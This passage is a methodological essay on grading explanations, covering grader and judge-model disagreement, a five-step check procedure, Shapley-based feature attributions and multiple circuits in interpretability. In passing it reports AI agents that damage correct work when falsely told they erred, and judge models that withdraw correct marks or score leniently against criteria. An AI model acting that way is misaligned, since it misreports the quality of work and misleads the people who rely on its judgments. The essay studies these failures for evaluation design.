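People can also agree on a label for different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the human explanations into eight types of reasoning, such as relying on general knowledge or noticing that the text doesn't mention something. Even when all four annotators chose the same label, only 76% of the pairs of explanations were of the same type. People sometimes gave the same reason for different labels, too. In a similar dataset, two people both pointed out that a text didn't say whether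 an author's hunches were realistic, but one labeled "the hunches weren't realistic" neutral and the other labeled it a contradiction.

Hong and colleagues found that a shared type of reasoning predicted a shared label better than a shared label predicted a shared type of reasoning. This is partly because some types of reasoning go with particular labels. For example, "the text doesn't mention it" usually leads to "neutral." The finding still matters for grading, because two graders can give the same mark for different reasons. One might mark "traffic rose" correct because it explains the difference from Monday, and the other because they accept any true cause. They agree about traffic but disagree about the task, so they would give different marks to "the new configuration had cut capacity."

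### A consistent difference can still be an error

Two studies from 2026 show that graders who keep disagreeing in the same direction sometimes, but not always, have different and equally valid standards.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute training session, they scored eight qualities, such as empathy and potential for harm, on five-point scales. The intraclass correlation across all ratings was only 0.27, so about 27% of the variation came from differences between the replies. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicide.

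Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different clinical frameworks. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and the third about the person's culture and circumstances. The lowest correlation, 0.09, was for "boundaries," or how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of AI. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 because they didn't explicitly say that they came from an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that the first psychiatrist gave a 4, the third gave 163 a 2.

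Jafari and colleagues argue that discussion can't resolve this, since one expert would have to abandon a clinical philosophy. That seems too pessimistic about the ratings. If the two experts had rated whether each reply says it comes from an AI and not a professional, they would probably have agreed about nearly every reply, though they would still have disagreed about whether it *should* say so. The study had only three raters, who rated each reply once, so it can't show how consistently each of them would rate the same reply again.

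*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) studied judge models that score answers against written criteria while another model is being trained. Across four training runs, the researchers excluded 25.35% of 25,600 answers because two judges, GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model, scored them too differently. GPT-4o-mini gave the higher score on 99.61% of the excluded answers, a difference at least as consistent as the one between the psychiatrists.

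One case that Liu and colleagues describe looks like a plain grading error. The question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, and the criteria required the answer that they should not. GPT-4o-mini gave 4.99 out of 5 to an answer that overriding her refusal could be justified, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96. The judges' instructions didn't specify which criteria were essential, but a nearly perfect score is hard to defend for an answer that contradicts one of them.

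In a second case, the criteria asked for the names of a hormone and a digestive process, and the answer gave only the hormone. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.00 and DeepSeek 2.63. Liu and colleagues treat both cases as differences in strictness. It seems better to separate them, since the instructions didn't say how much to deduct for a missing item and both scores here could be reasonable.

The test, then, is whether a grader's reason contradicts a written rule or fills a gap in the rules. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example of a gap. Three examiners graded 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.75 on the ten answers where the official regulation settled the mark, and −0.34 on the other five, which all answered the same question. The regulation doesn't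 say how to grade an answer that reaches the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave them 1 or 2.

It's unclear how often different frameworks cause graders to disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined physicians' grades of AI answers to medical questions and found only small differences between individual physicians. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the uncertainty came from missing information that someone could have supplied, while genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variance, so most of the disagreement is still unexplained. Still, the result suggests checking the question for missing information before concluding that graders have different frameworks.

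### Five checks, in order

These findings suggest a standard for deciding whether two graders' disagreement about an explanation is an error. The evaluator applies a series of checks in order and stops at the first one that answers the question.

| Check | Outcome | Verdict | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Is each cited cause true? | A mark depends on a false claim | Factual error | Correct the mark, and the answer key if necessary |
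| | Nobody can tell | Unresolved | Look for the missing fact; if it can't be found, leave the answer out of the score and count it separately |
| 2. Did both graders assume the same foil? | No, although the question stated it | Misread question | Have the grader mark the answer again |
| | No, and the question left it open | None yet | Fix the foil, have both graders mark the answer again and go to check 3 |
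| | Yes | None yet | Go to check 4 |
| 3. Do they still disagree with the foil fixed? | No | Legitimate disagreement, caused by the question | Keep the first marks under their own foils and rewrite the question |
| | Yes | None yet | Go to check 4 |
| 4. Does each grader stand by their reasons on a second look? | One withdraws a reason | Slip | Correct the mark and keep the original on record |
| | A reason contradicts a written rule | Error, even if the grader stands by it | Correct the mark and check the grader's other marks |
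| | Both stand by reasons that fit the rules | None yet | Go to check 5 |
| 5. Is the remaining difference stable? | Yes, and each grader can state the standard behind it | Legitimate difference of framework | Report the results under each framework |
| | No | Noise | Collect more marks |

The truth check comes first because a cause that never happened is wrong for every foil. The foil check comes before the second look because graders with different foils can both stand by their reasons however often they look again. Under Weber-Genzel and colleagues' rule, neither grader would be in error, which is correct, but the evaluator wouldn't learn that one extra clause in the question would have prevented the dispute.

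The same checks work for two AI systems that give different answers, such as the rise in traffic and the new configuration. When the question doesn't state the foil, neither system has made an error.

For the second look, an evaluator can wait some weeks, then show each grader both sets of reasons without names and ask which ones make sense. The evaluator should not suggest that the grader was wrong, especially if the grader is a language model. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) is about AI agents that damage correct work when someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. A judge model could likewise withdraw a correct mark just because somebody questioned it. To test for this, the evaluator can also ask for a second look at some undisputed marks. If the model withdraws those just as often, its withdrawals are weak evidence of which marks were wrong.

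The last check requires graders to mark the same answers twice. Suppose two graders disagree about 20 answers because one accepts an extra background condition and the other doesn't. A month later, they mark those answers again without seeing their first marks. If they split the same way on 18 of the 20, the difference is stable. If each had chosen at random between "correct" and "incorrect," they would have split the same way on only about 5.

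Stable differences seem to be common. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) finds that the four annotators in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study used the labels in different proportions, and Hong and colleagues found that one of them inferred things from general knowledge in 30% of explanations, while another did so in 12%. But a habit, such as marking strictly when tired, isn't yet a framework, so the table requires graders to state the standard behind their marks, ideally before they start, as Jafari and colleagues recommend.

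Some disagreement may remain that nobody can trace to a reason. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 21 judge models that chose the better of two responses. When two judges disagreed about particular qualities of the responses, they picked different winners in 21.8% of cases. When the study found no such disagreement, they still picked different winners in 14.5% of cases. The judges might weigh the same qualities differently, which could be a framework, or their choices might be close to random. The only way to find out is to have each judge mark the same responses more than once.

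### The checks applied to the outage

The table applies the standard to pairs of graders marking answers to "Why did the service fail on Tuesday?"

| Answer | What the graders did | Settled at | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hackers broke in | One believed a rumor and marked it correct; the security logs show no break-in | Check 1 | Factual error |
| The new configuration had cut capacity | One had Monday in mind and marked it incorrect; the other had the other region in mind and marked it correct | Check 3 | Legitimate, caused by the question |
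| Traffic rose | Both had Monday in mind, but one misread Monday's traffic as high and later noticed | Check 4 | Slip |
| Traffic rose, the configuration was new and there was no standby | The rules allow one cause; one grader gave full marks anyway | Check 4 | Error in applying a rule |
| Traffic rose, and the service was on the new configuration | One read the second half as background, the other as a claim that something had changed; both said the same a month later | Check 5 | Legitimate difference of framework |

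If the question had named Monday as the foil, the second grader of the configuration answer would have made an error. It didn't, and both graders mark the answer incorrect once they know the engineer meant Monday. The evaluator keeps the earlier "correct" mark as a grade for the question about the other region.

The last row shows a gap in the rules like the one in the bar exam. One grader reads an answer in whatever way makes it true, and the other reads it as the engineer probably would. A new rule could settle this for the next evaluation, for example by having graders imagine an engineer who knows nothing about the configuration. It would be unfair to count either grader's existing marks as errors, because the rule didn't exist when they graded.

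A disagreement about helpfulness can last longer. If the engineer compares the outage with the day last month, for example, the rise in traffic and the new configuration are both relevant. One grader prefers "the new configuration had cut capacity" because the company can undo it. Another prefers "traffic rose" because that was more unusual. If the engineer wants to prevent another outage, the grader who prefers the configuration explanation has the better case. If nobody knows what the engineer wants, both preferences are reasonable, and the evaluator should report both.

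### Three objections

A system's defenders could try to justify almost any true but irrelevant answer by inventing a foil for it afterward. Kitcher and Salmon raised a similar objection to van Fraassen, but they invented a relevance relation rather than a foil.

Recording the foil before anyone reads the answers prevents this, as long as the evaluator can prove when it was recorded. An evaluator could save the foils the way Han and Kim (2026) saved their hypotheses and selection rules in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They put them in a version-controlled file before the judge models scored anything, and listed every later change with its date. If a reasonable foil turns up late, the evaluator shouldn't ignore it, but should accept it only if something in the original context supports it, such as an earlier message about the other region. The evaluator should then re-mark every system's answers,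 including those that the new foil hurts. If nobody recorded a foil, people who haven't seen the answers can write down what they think the asker meant.

More seriously, the checks start from a disagreement, so they miss any error that all the graders share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judge models was worth only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), two judge models agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality of a literature review, including those on which they matched experts poorly. The study suggests that both favored polished writing.

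Clearer rules don't necessarily bring judges closer to human experts. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric that five judge models disagreed about most. On news summaries, this raised the judges' agreement with each other by 0.069 (measured by alpha), but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change.

Judge models can also share one framework, which hides a legitimate disagreement. In the Thai study, 22 of 26 judge models gave the disputed answers scores in or near the range used by the two more generous examiners, and none consistently marked like the strict one. Three leading models had an alpha of 0.77 on the 15 answers, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. An evaluator who used only those models would have found little disagreement to investigate. These results come from one exam question, but they show how alpha can be high because no judge represents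 one of the legitimate views.

Someone has to check a random sample of the marks that all the graders agreed on, using the logs and the graders' written reasons. If a sample of 60 contains no errors, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the error rate among all the agreed marks is below 5%. It also helps to slip in some answers whose correct marks are already known, such as one that gives a plausible but false cause.

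Finally, a framework can be stable and clearly stated but still wrong. GPT-4o-mini was extremely consistent in its leniency, and an astrologer could apply a consistent standard to explanations of the outage. Clinical experience doesn't guarantee an accurate framework either. Jafari and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians' judgments of suicide risk are only slightly better than chance.

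Most frameworks combine values with factual claims, and the factual claims can go back to check 1. One of the psychiatrists thought that a safe but cold reply makes people close the chat and not try again. A study of real users could test that claim, and also whether reminding people that they are talking to an AI changes what they do. If a claim turns out to be false, marks that depend on it are errors, even if the grader was sincere. A disagreement is therefore legitimate as long as nobody has shown either side to be wrong.

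Evidence can't settle the part of a disagreement that depends on values, such as how much risk to accept in return for helping more people. Averaging doesn't settle it either. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 4 and another gives it 2, the average is 3, which neither would defend. Jafari and colleagues call this a policy choice, and they're right that anyone who publishes the average has made one. When an evaluation needs a single score, its designers should choose a framework openly and explain why.

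### What an evaluation should report

A reader who wants to judge an evaluation of AI explanations needs to know:

- the exact questions, with the foil for each, when the evaluators recorded it and any later changes
- what the graders saw, including the facts of the case and the marking rules
- every grader's original marks and reasons, from before any discussion
- agreement on truth, relevance and helpfulness separately, and for each foil, both as a percentage and corrected for chance
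- how many disagreements each check settled, with what verdict, and how many stayed unresolved
- how many unanimous marks the evaluators checked, and how many were wrong
- each system's score under every framework that the evaluators accepted as legitimate, if the choice changes the ranking

Evaluators who compare a judge model with people also need to say what they measured each against. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* found that judges often seemed to match or beat people when researchers compared the judges' labels with several people's combined labels. With a matched comparison, people did better overall on all three tests.

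If the evaluators change a rule partway through grading, they need to re-mark the affected answers before publishing, as *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* requires for its own scoring rules.

Here is how the counts might look, with invented numbers. Two graders mark the relevance of 200 answers and disagree about 60.

| Verdict | Disagreements |
| --- | --- |
| Factual error | 8 |
| Legitimate, caused by an unstated foil | 24 |
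| Slip | 10 |
| Error in applying a rule | 6 |
| Legitimate difference of framework | 7 |
| Noise | 3 |
| Unresolved | 2 |

At first, the graders agreed on 70% of the answers, with 60 disagreements. After the evaluator fixed the foils and corrected the errors, 12 disagreements remained and agreement rose to 94%. Because the evaluator reached 94% by removing disagreements, reporting only that figure would make the graders look more reliable than they were. The 70% alone could make them look careless, although the largest group of disagreements, 24 of the 60, came from how the questions were written.

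## Grading explanations of a model's own output

The same kinds of disagreement come up when people ask why an AI system produced a particular output. For the picture labeled "spider," a grader has to find out whether the program responded to the animal's legs or to a web in the background. This is easier in one way than investigating an outage, because anyone with access to the program can change the picture and run it again.

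A *feature attribution* is a numerical explanation that divides a model's output among its inputs, or *features*. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.6 and the average applicant gets 0.3. An attribution might assign 0.2 of the difference to the applicant's debts and 0.1 to a short job history. An attribution method computes these numbers by comparing the applicant with a *reference distribution*, a weighted set of inputs that here consists of all applicants. The reference distribution plays the same role as the contrast class of a why-question.

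### How often attribution methods disagree

Different methods often give different attributions for the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 (88%) almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output.

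Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these habits. Suppose two methods explain why a model rejected a loan application. Method A ranks the top three features in the order debts (+), income (+) and age (−), where a plus means the feature counted toward rejection. Method B ranks them in the order debts (+), age (+) and income (+).

| Measure | What it calculates | Methods A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
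| Feature agreement | Share of the top *k* features that both lists contain | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both lists contain at the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features that both put in the same order | 2/3 |

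The first four measures cover the top *k* features (here, three), and the last two cover any features the user chooses. So these two methods agree completely or only a third of the time, depending on the measure.

The researchers then compared six popular explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on data about American criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between two methods that scored whole regions and 0.001 between two that scored individual pixels.

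In a separate study, practitioners were asked which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favorite method, or didn't know how to decide. The methods and models are from 2022 or earlier, but the measures still show only how far two attributions differ, not whether they answer the same question.

### The Shapley value

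Many attribution methods use the *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It divides a payoff among players who produced it together. For an attribution, the players are the features and the payoff is the difference between the model's output and a reference output. Feature *i* gets

φᵢ = (1/M) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(M − 1, |S|)

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*. The payoff when only the features in S are present is v(S), so the term in square brackets is the change in payoff from adding *i*. |S| is the number of features in S, and C(M − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size that leave out *i*. The formula gives the same result as adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change that *i* makes.

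The Shapley value is the only way of dividing a payoff that has four properties: a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, players who always contribute equally get equal shares, the shares add up to the whole payoff, and a player's shares in two games add up to that player's share in the combined game. To apply it to a model's features, someone must first decide what it means for a feature to be "absent," because the model needs a value for every feature. The uniqueness proof applies only after that decision, so it doesn't show that there is only one correct attribution. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) points out that researchers have made this decision in several ways, which give very different results.

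### One hiring decision, four comparisons

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how much this matters with the example of a moving company that uses a simple rule to hire movers. One possible rule hires every man, and the other hires only men who lift well. A score of 1 means "hire."

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Score if the rule uses sex alone | Score if it uses sex and lifting |
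| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman, lifts poorly | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, lifts well | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Man, lifts poorly | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Man, lifts well | 50% | 1 | 1 |

Both rules hire a man who lifts well. Four methods based on the Shapley value explain his score as follows.

| Method | Sex-only rule: sex | Sex-only rule: lifting | Sex-and-lifting rule: sex | Sex-and-lifting rule: lifting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
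| SHAP, as first defined | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| QII | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| IME | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

For the rule that hires men who lift well, KernelSHAP gives lifting nine times as much credit as sex, while IME gives them equal credit. Both calculations are correct. We can see where the numbers come from by comparing the man with one kind of applicant at a time.

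A woman who lifts poorly scores 0, and a man who lifts well scores 1. If we start with the woman and change her sex and lifting one at a time, the score stays at 0 until the second change, so that change gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives sex and lifting 0.5 each. If we start with a man who lifts poorly instead, only lifting differs, so it gets the full 1. The table lists all four comparisons and the weight each method gives them.

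| Compared with | Credit to sex | Credit to lifting | Weight in KernelSHAP | Weight in IME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman, lifts poorly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Woman, lifts well | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Man, lifts poorly | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Man, lifts well | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

KernelSHAP weights each comparison by its share of the actual applicants:

- sex: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.05
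- lifting: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0 × 0 + 0.40 × 1 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.45

IME weights all four equally:

- sex: 0.25 × (0.5 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0.375
- lifting: 0.25 × (0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0) = 0.375

Merrick and Taly prove that this works in general for KernelSHAP, QII and IME. Each method's attributions are averages of attributions against single references, and the methods differ only in how they weight the references.

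Each row of the table corresponds to a different contrastive question. The answer to "Why did the company hire him rather than a man who lifts poorly?" is "lifting," and the answer to "Why him rather than a woman who lifts well?" is "sex." KernelSHAP's 0.45 comes almost entirely from the first question, because many applicants are men who lift poorly. IME weights the two questions equally, although no woman who lifts well has applied. Half of KernelSHAP's weight goes to comparisons with men just like him, which contribute nothing because there is no difference to explain.

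So a grader who used KernelSHAP's numbers as the answer key would mark IME's wrong because they correspond to a different mix of questions. The note that specifies the foil should also include the reference distribution. If the question is why the company hired this man rather than the applicants it rejected, the references are 20% women who lift poorly and 80% men who lift poorly. Sex then gets 0.1 and lifting gets 0.9, which matches none of the four methods' results.

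### Credit for a feature the rule never uses

SHAP's result for the sex-only rule is harder to defend because it divides the credit equally between sex and lifting, even though lifting doesn't affect who gets hired under that rule.

The reason is that SHAP, as first defined, treats an absent feature as unknown. It asks what score we would expect if we knew only the features that are present. The rule hires 90% of applicants, so without any information the expected score is 0.9. Once we know that an applicant lifts well, we can infer that he is a man, because no woman who lifts well has applied. The expected score rises to 1, just as it would if we learned his sex directly. Each feature supplies the missing 0.1 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each gets 0.05. (KernelSHAP is an approximation to SHAP that ignores the correlation between features, which is why it credits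 lifting with nothing.)

Merrick and Taly consider this result misleading, especially for someone checking whether the rule is fair, because it makes a rule based only on sex look as if it were half based on ability. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a real model. Seven of the ten features in their data on diabetes patients had no effect on the model's predictions, yet this kind of attribution gave them credit.

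Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that some researchers want an attribution to pick up indirect influence. In redlining, for instance, a lender turns people down because of their neighborhood, which can serve as a proxy for race. If the lender's model never used race, a method that ignores correlations would give race no credit, while one that follows correlations could reveal the connection.

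Whether SHAP's answer is an error therefore depends on what someone uses it to claim. A grader should mark "The rule took his lifting into account" as a factual error, but "Knowing that he lifts well makes it more certain that the rule would hire him" is true. In van Fraassen's terms, these claims differ in their relevance relation (the sort of connection that counts as an answer), not in their foil. Most people who ask why a model rejected them probably want to know what the model used, so a grader should count crediting lifting as an error unless the question was explicitly about correlation.

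Following correlations also makes the answer key less stable. Kumar and colleagues show that if a dataset contains an exact copy of a feature, the credits depend on whether the copy counts as a separate feature, even though the model's predictions stay the same. Two fairness audits of the same model could then report different numbers.

### When the foil is an average

Kumar and colleagues also object to using a model's average output as the reference. The credits from a standard method add up to the difference between the model's output and that average, so they explain why the model gave this score rather than the average. But the model may never give the average score, and perhaps nobody expected it to. The hiring rule based on sex and lifting has an average score of 0.5, which no applicant can get. Hardly anyone would ask why the man scored 1 rather than 0.5, which is what KernelSHAP's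 credits of 0.05 and 0.45 explain.

Merrick and Taly reply that the person asking should choose the references. For a student who asks why grading software gave an essay a B+, they suggest comparing the essay with those that got an A−, not with every essay. They also tried this on a loan-default model that had rejected a high-income applicant with a risk score of 0.28.

| Feature | Credit compared with all applicants | Credit compared with accepted applicants |
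| --- | --- | --- |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts came first either way. But someone who saw only the first column would conclude that debts, credit score and income had nothing to do with the rejection.

Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) narrow the comparison further in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*. They compare a rejected applicant only with similar people whom the model accepted, because someone with a new account and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with established homeowners. On three public datasets, this approach did better than other reference distributions on the researchers' own measure of how well an attribution helps people get a different result.

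Choosing the references well removes the objection to the average, but the average can still hide large effects that cancel out. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour. The hour of the day got an average credit of only 3 rentals, yet it had the largest effect of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, sometimes upward and sometimes downward. They suggest grouping the references that give similar attributions and reporting each group separately, much like an answer key sorted by foil. In another example, a model gave one person a surprisingly low chance of earning over $50,000. Marital status mattered most when that person was compared with one group of references, and education mattered most in the comparison with another.

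A large credit also doesn't show what to change. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score equal to 2 − (x − 1)², where x varies around zero. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, and the average score is 0, so x gets a credit of 2. Any change to x would lower that person's score, even though the large credit might suggest raising x further.

Some comparisons also rely on cases that don't appear in the data. To compare the hired man with a woman who lifts poorly, the method has to score a woman who lifts well, but no applicant is one. This causes no problem here because we know the rule. A model trained on these applicants would have to extrapolate, and the resulting score would affect the attribution. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which people exploited this weakness to build models that discriminated against real applicants but produced innocent-looking attributions.

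### What newer studies add

Researchers increasingly treat disagreement between methods as a sign that the methods rest on different assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that disagreement is informative only when the methods share the same reference, the same definition of an absent feature, and a few more technical choices. They recommend checking first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their references and definitions, and then measuring the approximation error. Researchers should report that the methods really disagree only if all of these match. Sarpong and Commey also think it is correct for an attribution to change with the reference, as long as the researcher states the reference and doesn't present the result as the only possible one.

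By this standard, much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured may not be real disagreement. Their methods included raw gradients, which show how much a tiny change in each feature would affect the output, and KernelSHAP, which compares whole inputs. It would be surprising if the two always agreed. Even a single method can give different explanations when its settings change. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, describes earlier work on a method that covers part of a picture with a gray square and records how the output changes. Changing the size of the square can change which region the method highlights.

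In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) trace disagreements between methods to correlated features, as in the sex-only rule, and to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. For instance, bicycle rentals peak at rush hour on working days but in the afternoon on other days. Their program splits the data into regions where correlations and interactions are weak and computes attributions within each. After at most three rounds of splitting, 2% to 16% of the original disagreement remained, depending on the model and the pair of methods.

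This supports the idea that methods disagree partly because they make different comparisons, since each region has its own, narrower reference distribution. But the program chooses the regions to increase agreement, so the user may get an answer to a different question from the one they asked. If we look only at men in the hiring example, every method gives sex a credit of zero because the men don't differ in sex, so someone investigating sex discrimination would learn nothing from the methods' agreement.

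An attribution also depends on which model it explains, even when models make the same predictions. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, studied 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have very different attributions. Attributions agreed strongly between models of the same type, but much less between models of different types, such as a decision-tree model and a linear one. In the hiring example, if the only applicants were men who lift well and women who lift poorly, a rule based on sex, a rule based on lifting and a rule based on both would all hire the same people. Compared with a rejected woman, a hired man would owe his score entirely to sex under the first rule, entirely to lifting under the second, and half to each under the third. All three explanations would be correct, each for its own rule. A grader therefore can't use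 an attribution for one model as the answer key for another.

Having several defensible explanations also makes abuse possible. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) note in *Why do explanations fail?* that disagreement between explanations can help users by giving them more than one view of a model, but that a company could also pick whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look best. As with foils that people invent afterward, the remedy is for someone to record the reference distribution before seeing any attributions.

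### Several mechanisms for the same behavior

Attributions deal with a model's inputs. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain what happens between input and output by working out what algorithm a neural network runs and which parts of the network run it. Researchers call such a part a *circuit*.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's usual tests pick out a single explanation. They trained very small networks so they could check huge numbers of possible explanations one by one. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

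The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they removed everything outside a candidate circuit and checked whether the circuit alone still gave the right outputs. For each circuit that passed, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. In the algorithm-first search, they started from a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing those neurons always affected the output as the formula predicted.

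The first search found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of 535.8 possible interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. The second tried only two formulas but found 159 perfect matches, including some for both formulas. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. (These figures leave out networks where a search found nothing.) No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match for a formula.

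Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

### Why a foil doesn't settle the mechanism

Stating the foil narrows down the causes of the outage because each comparison holds different things fixed. It needn't help here, since Méloux and colleagues had already fixed what they wanted to explain and the tests an explanation had to pass. Take two formulas for XOR:

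- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Suppose someone asks why the network gives 1 when A is 1 and B is 0, rather than 0 as it does when both are 1. Under the first formula, the answer is that the "A and B" step is off, while under the second, the answer is that the "A and not B" step is on. The fact and foil are the same in both cases, and both formulas predict the right output for every input. Choosing a different input as the foil therefore can't show which formula the network uses, so the grader needs evidence about the network's internal steps. In these experiments, even that evidence sometimes fit more than one formula.

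Some of these explanations can be true together. If two separate circuits can each produce the right output, the network may have a backup, just as Alice may have got her tan from both Rome and the salon. It is then correct to say that either circuit is enough to produce the behavior, but wrong to say that either is the only part of the network that matters. A grader should mark the claim as stated, because many explanations in this field go further than the tests support.

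Backups also turn up in language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions that take two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone usually made a model prefer "Simba" to "Scar." Yavuz then tested all 4,096 combinations of those 12 neurons for each question. In many cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer:

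| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions where separate groups each did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

In another experiment, the choice of comparison did matter. Yavuz picked 12 neurons in a small model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital-city questions also had almost no effect, because their activity was nearly the same every time. Like the data center's power supply in the outage, these neurons are necessary but don't explain why the model answered "Paris" rather than "Stockholm." The first test alone would have suggested that they help to find the capital.

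### Stricter tests, or several accepted answers

One reply to Méloux and colleagues is to make the tests stricter. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They see more promise in using several kinds of test and in requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Both would rule out some bad explanations, but nobody has shown that they would always leave just one.

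Another reply is to accept every explanation that serves its purpose, such as predicting what the network will do or helping people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this with physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This is reasonable for many purposes. For example, an engineer who only wants to change an answer from "Scar" to "Simba" can use any group of neurons that does so. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a model would behave safely in a new situation, because two explanations that fit every test so far may predict different behavior there.

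It also helps to check whether explanations that look different really are different. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for one simple task, copying a word that had followed the same words earlier. They used common words to find some circuits and rare words to find others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one kind of word generally worked on the other kind too. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that the researchers had trained to use two different rules.

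A grader needs to check each time whether circuits that pass such tests are the same answer in different words, because *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its circuits were not interchangeable. It is also unclear how many rival explanations there would be for a leading model's output, since nobody can list every circuit in a large network, and the language models in Makou and colleagues' and Yavuz's studies have fewer than two billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Until this is known, the sensible policy is to accept each explanation that passes the stated tests, and to deduct marks when an explanation is presented as the only one but the alternatives have not been ruled out.

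### Which checks carry over

Most checks for answers about the world also work for explanations of a model's output. Checking truth is often easier, since a grader can change the cited feature and rerun the model. This also works when a language model explains its answer in words. If it cites an applicant's income, the grader can change the income and see whether the decision changes. If the decision stays the same, that is strong evidence against the explanation, though the grader should also try changing features together in case another feature was enough by itself to produce the decision.

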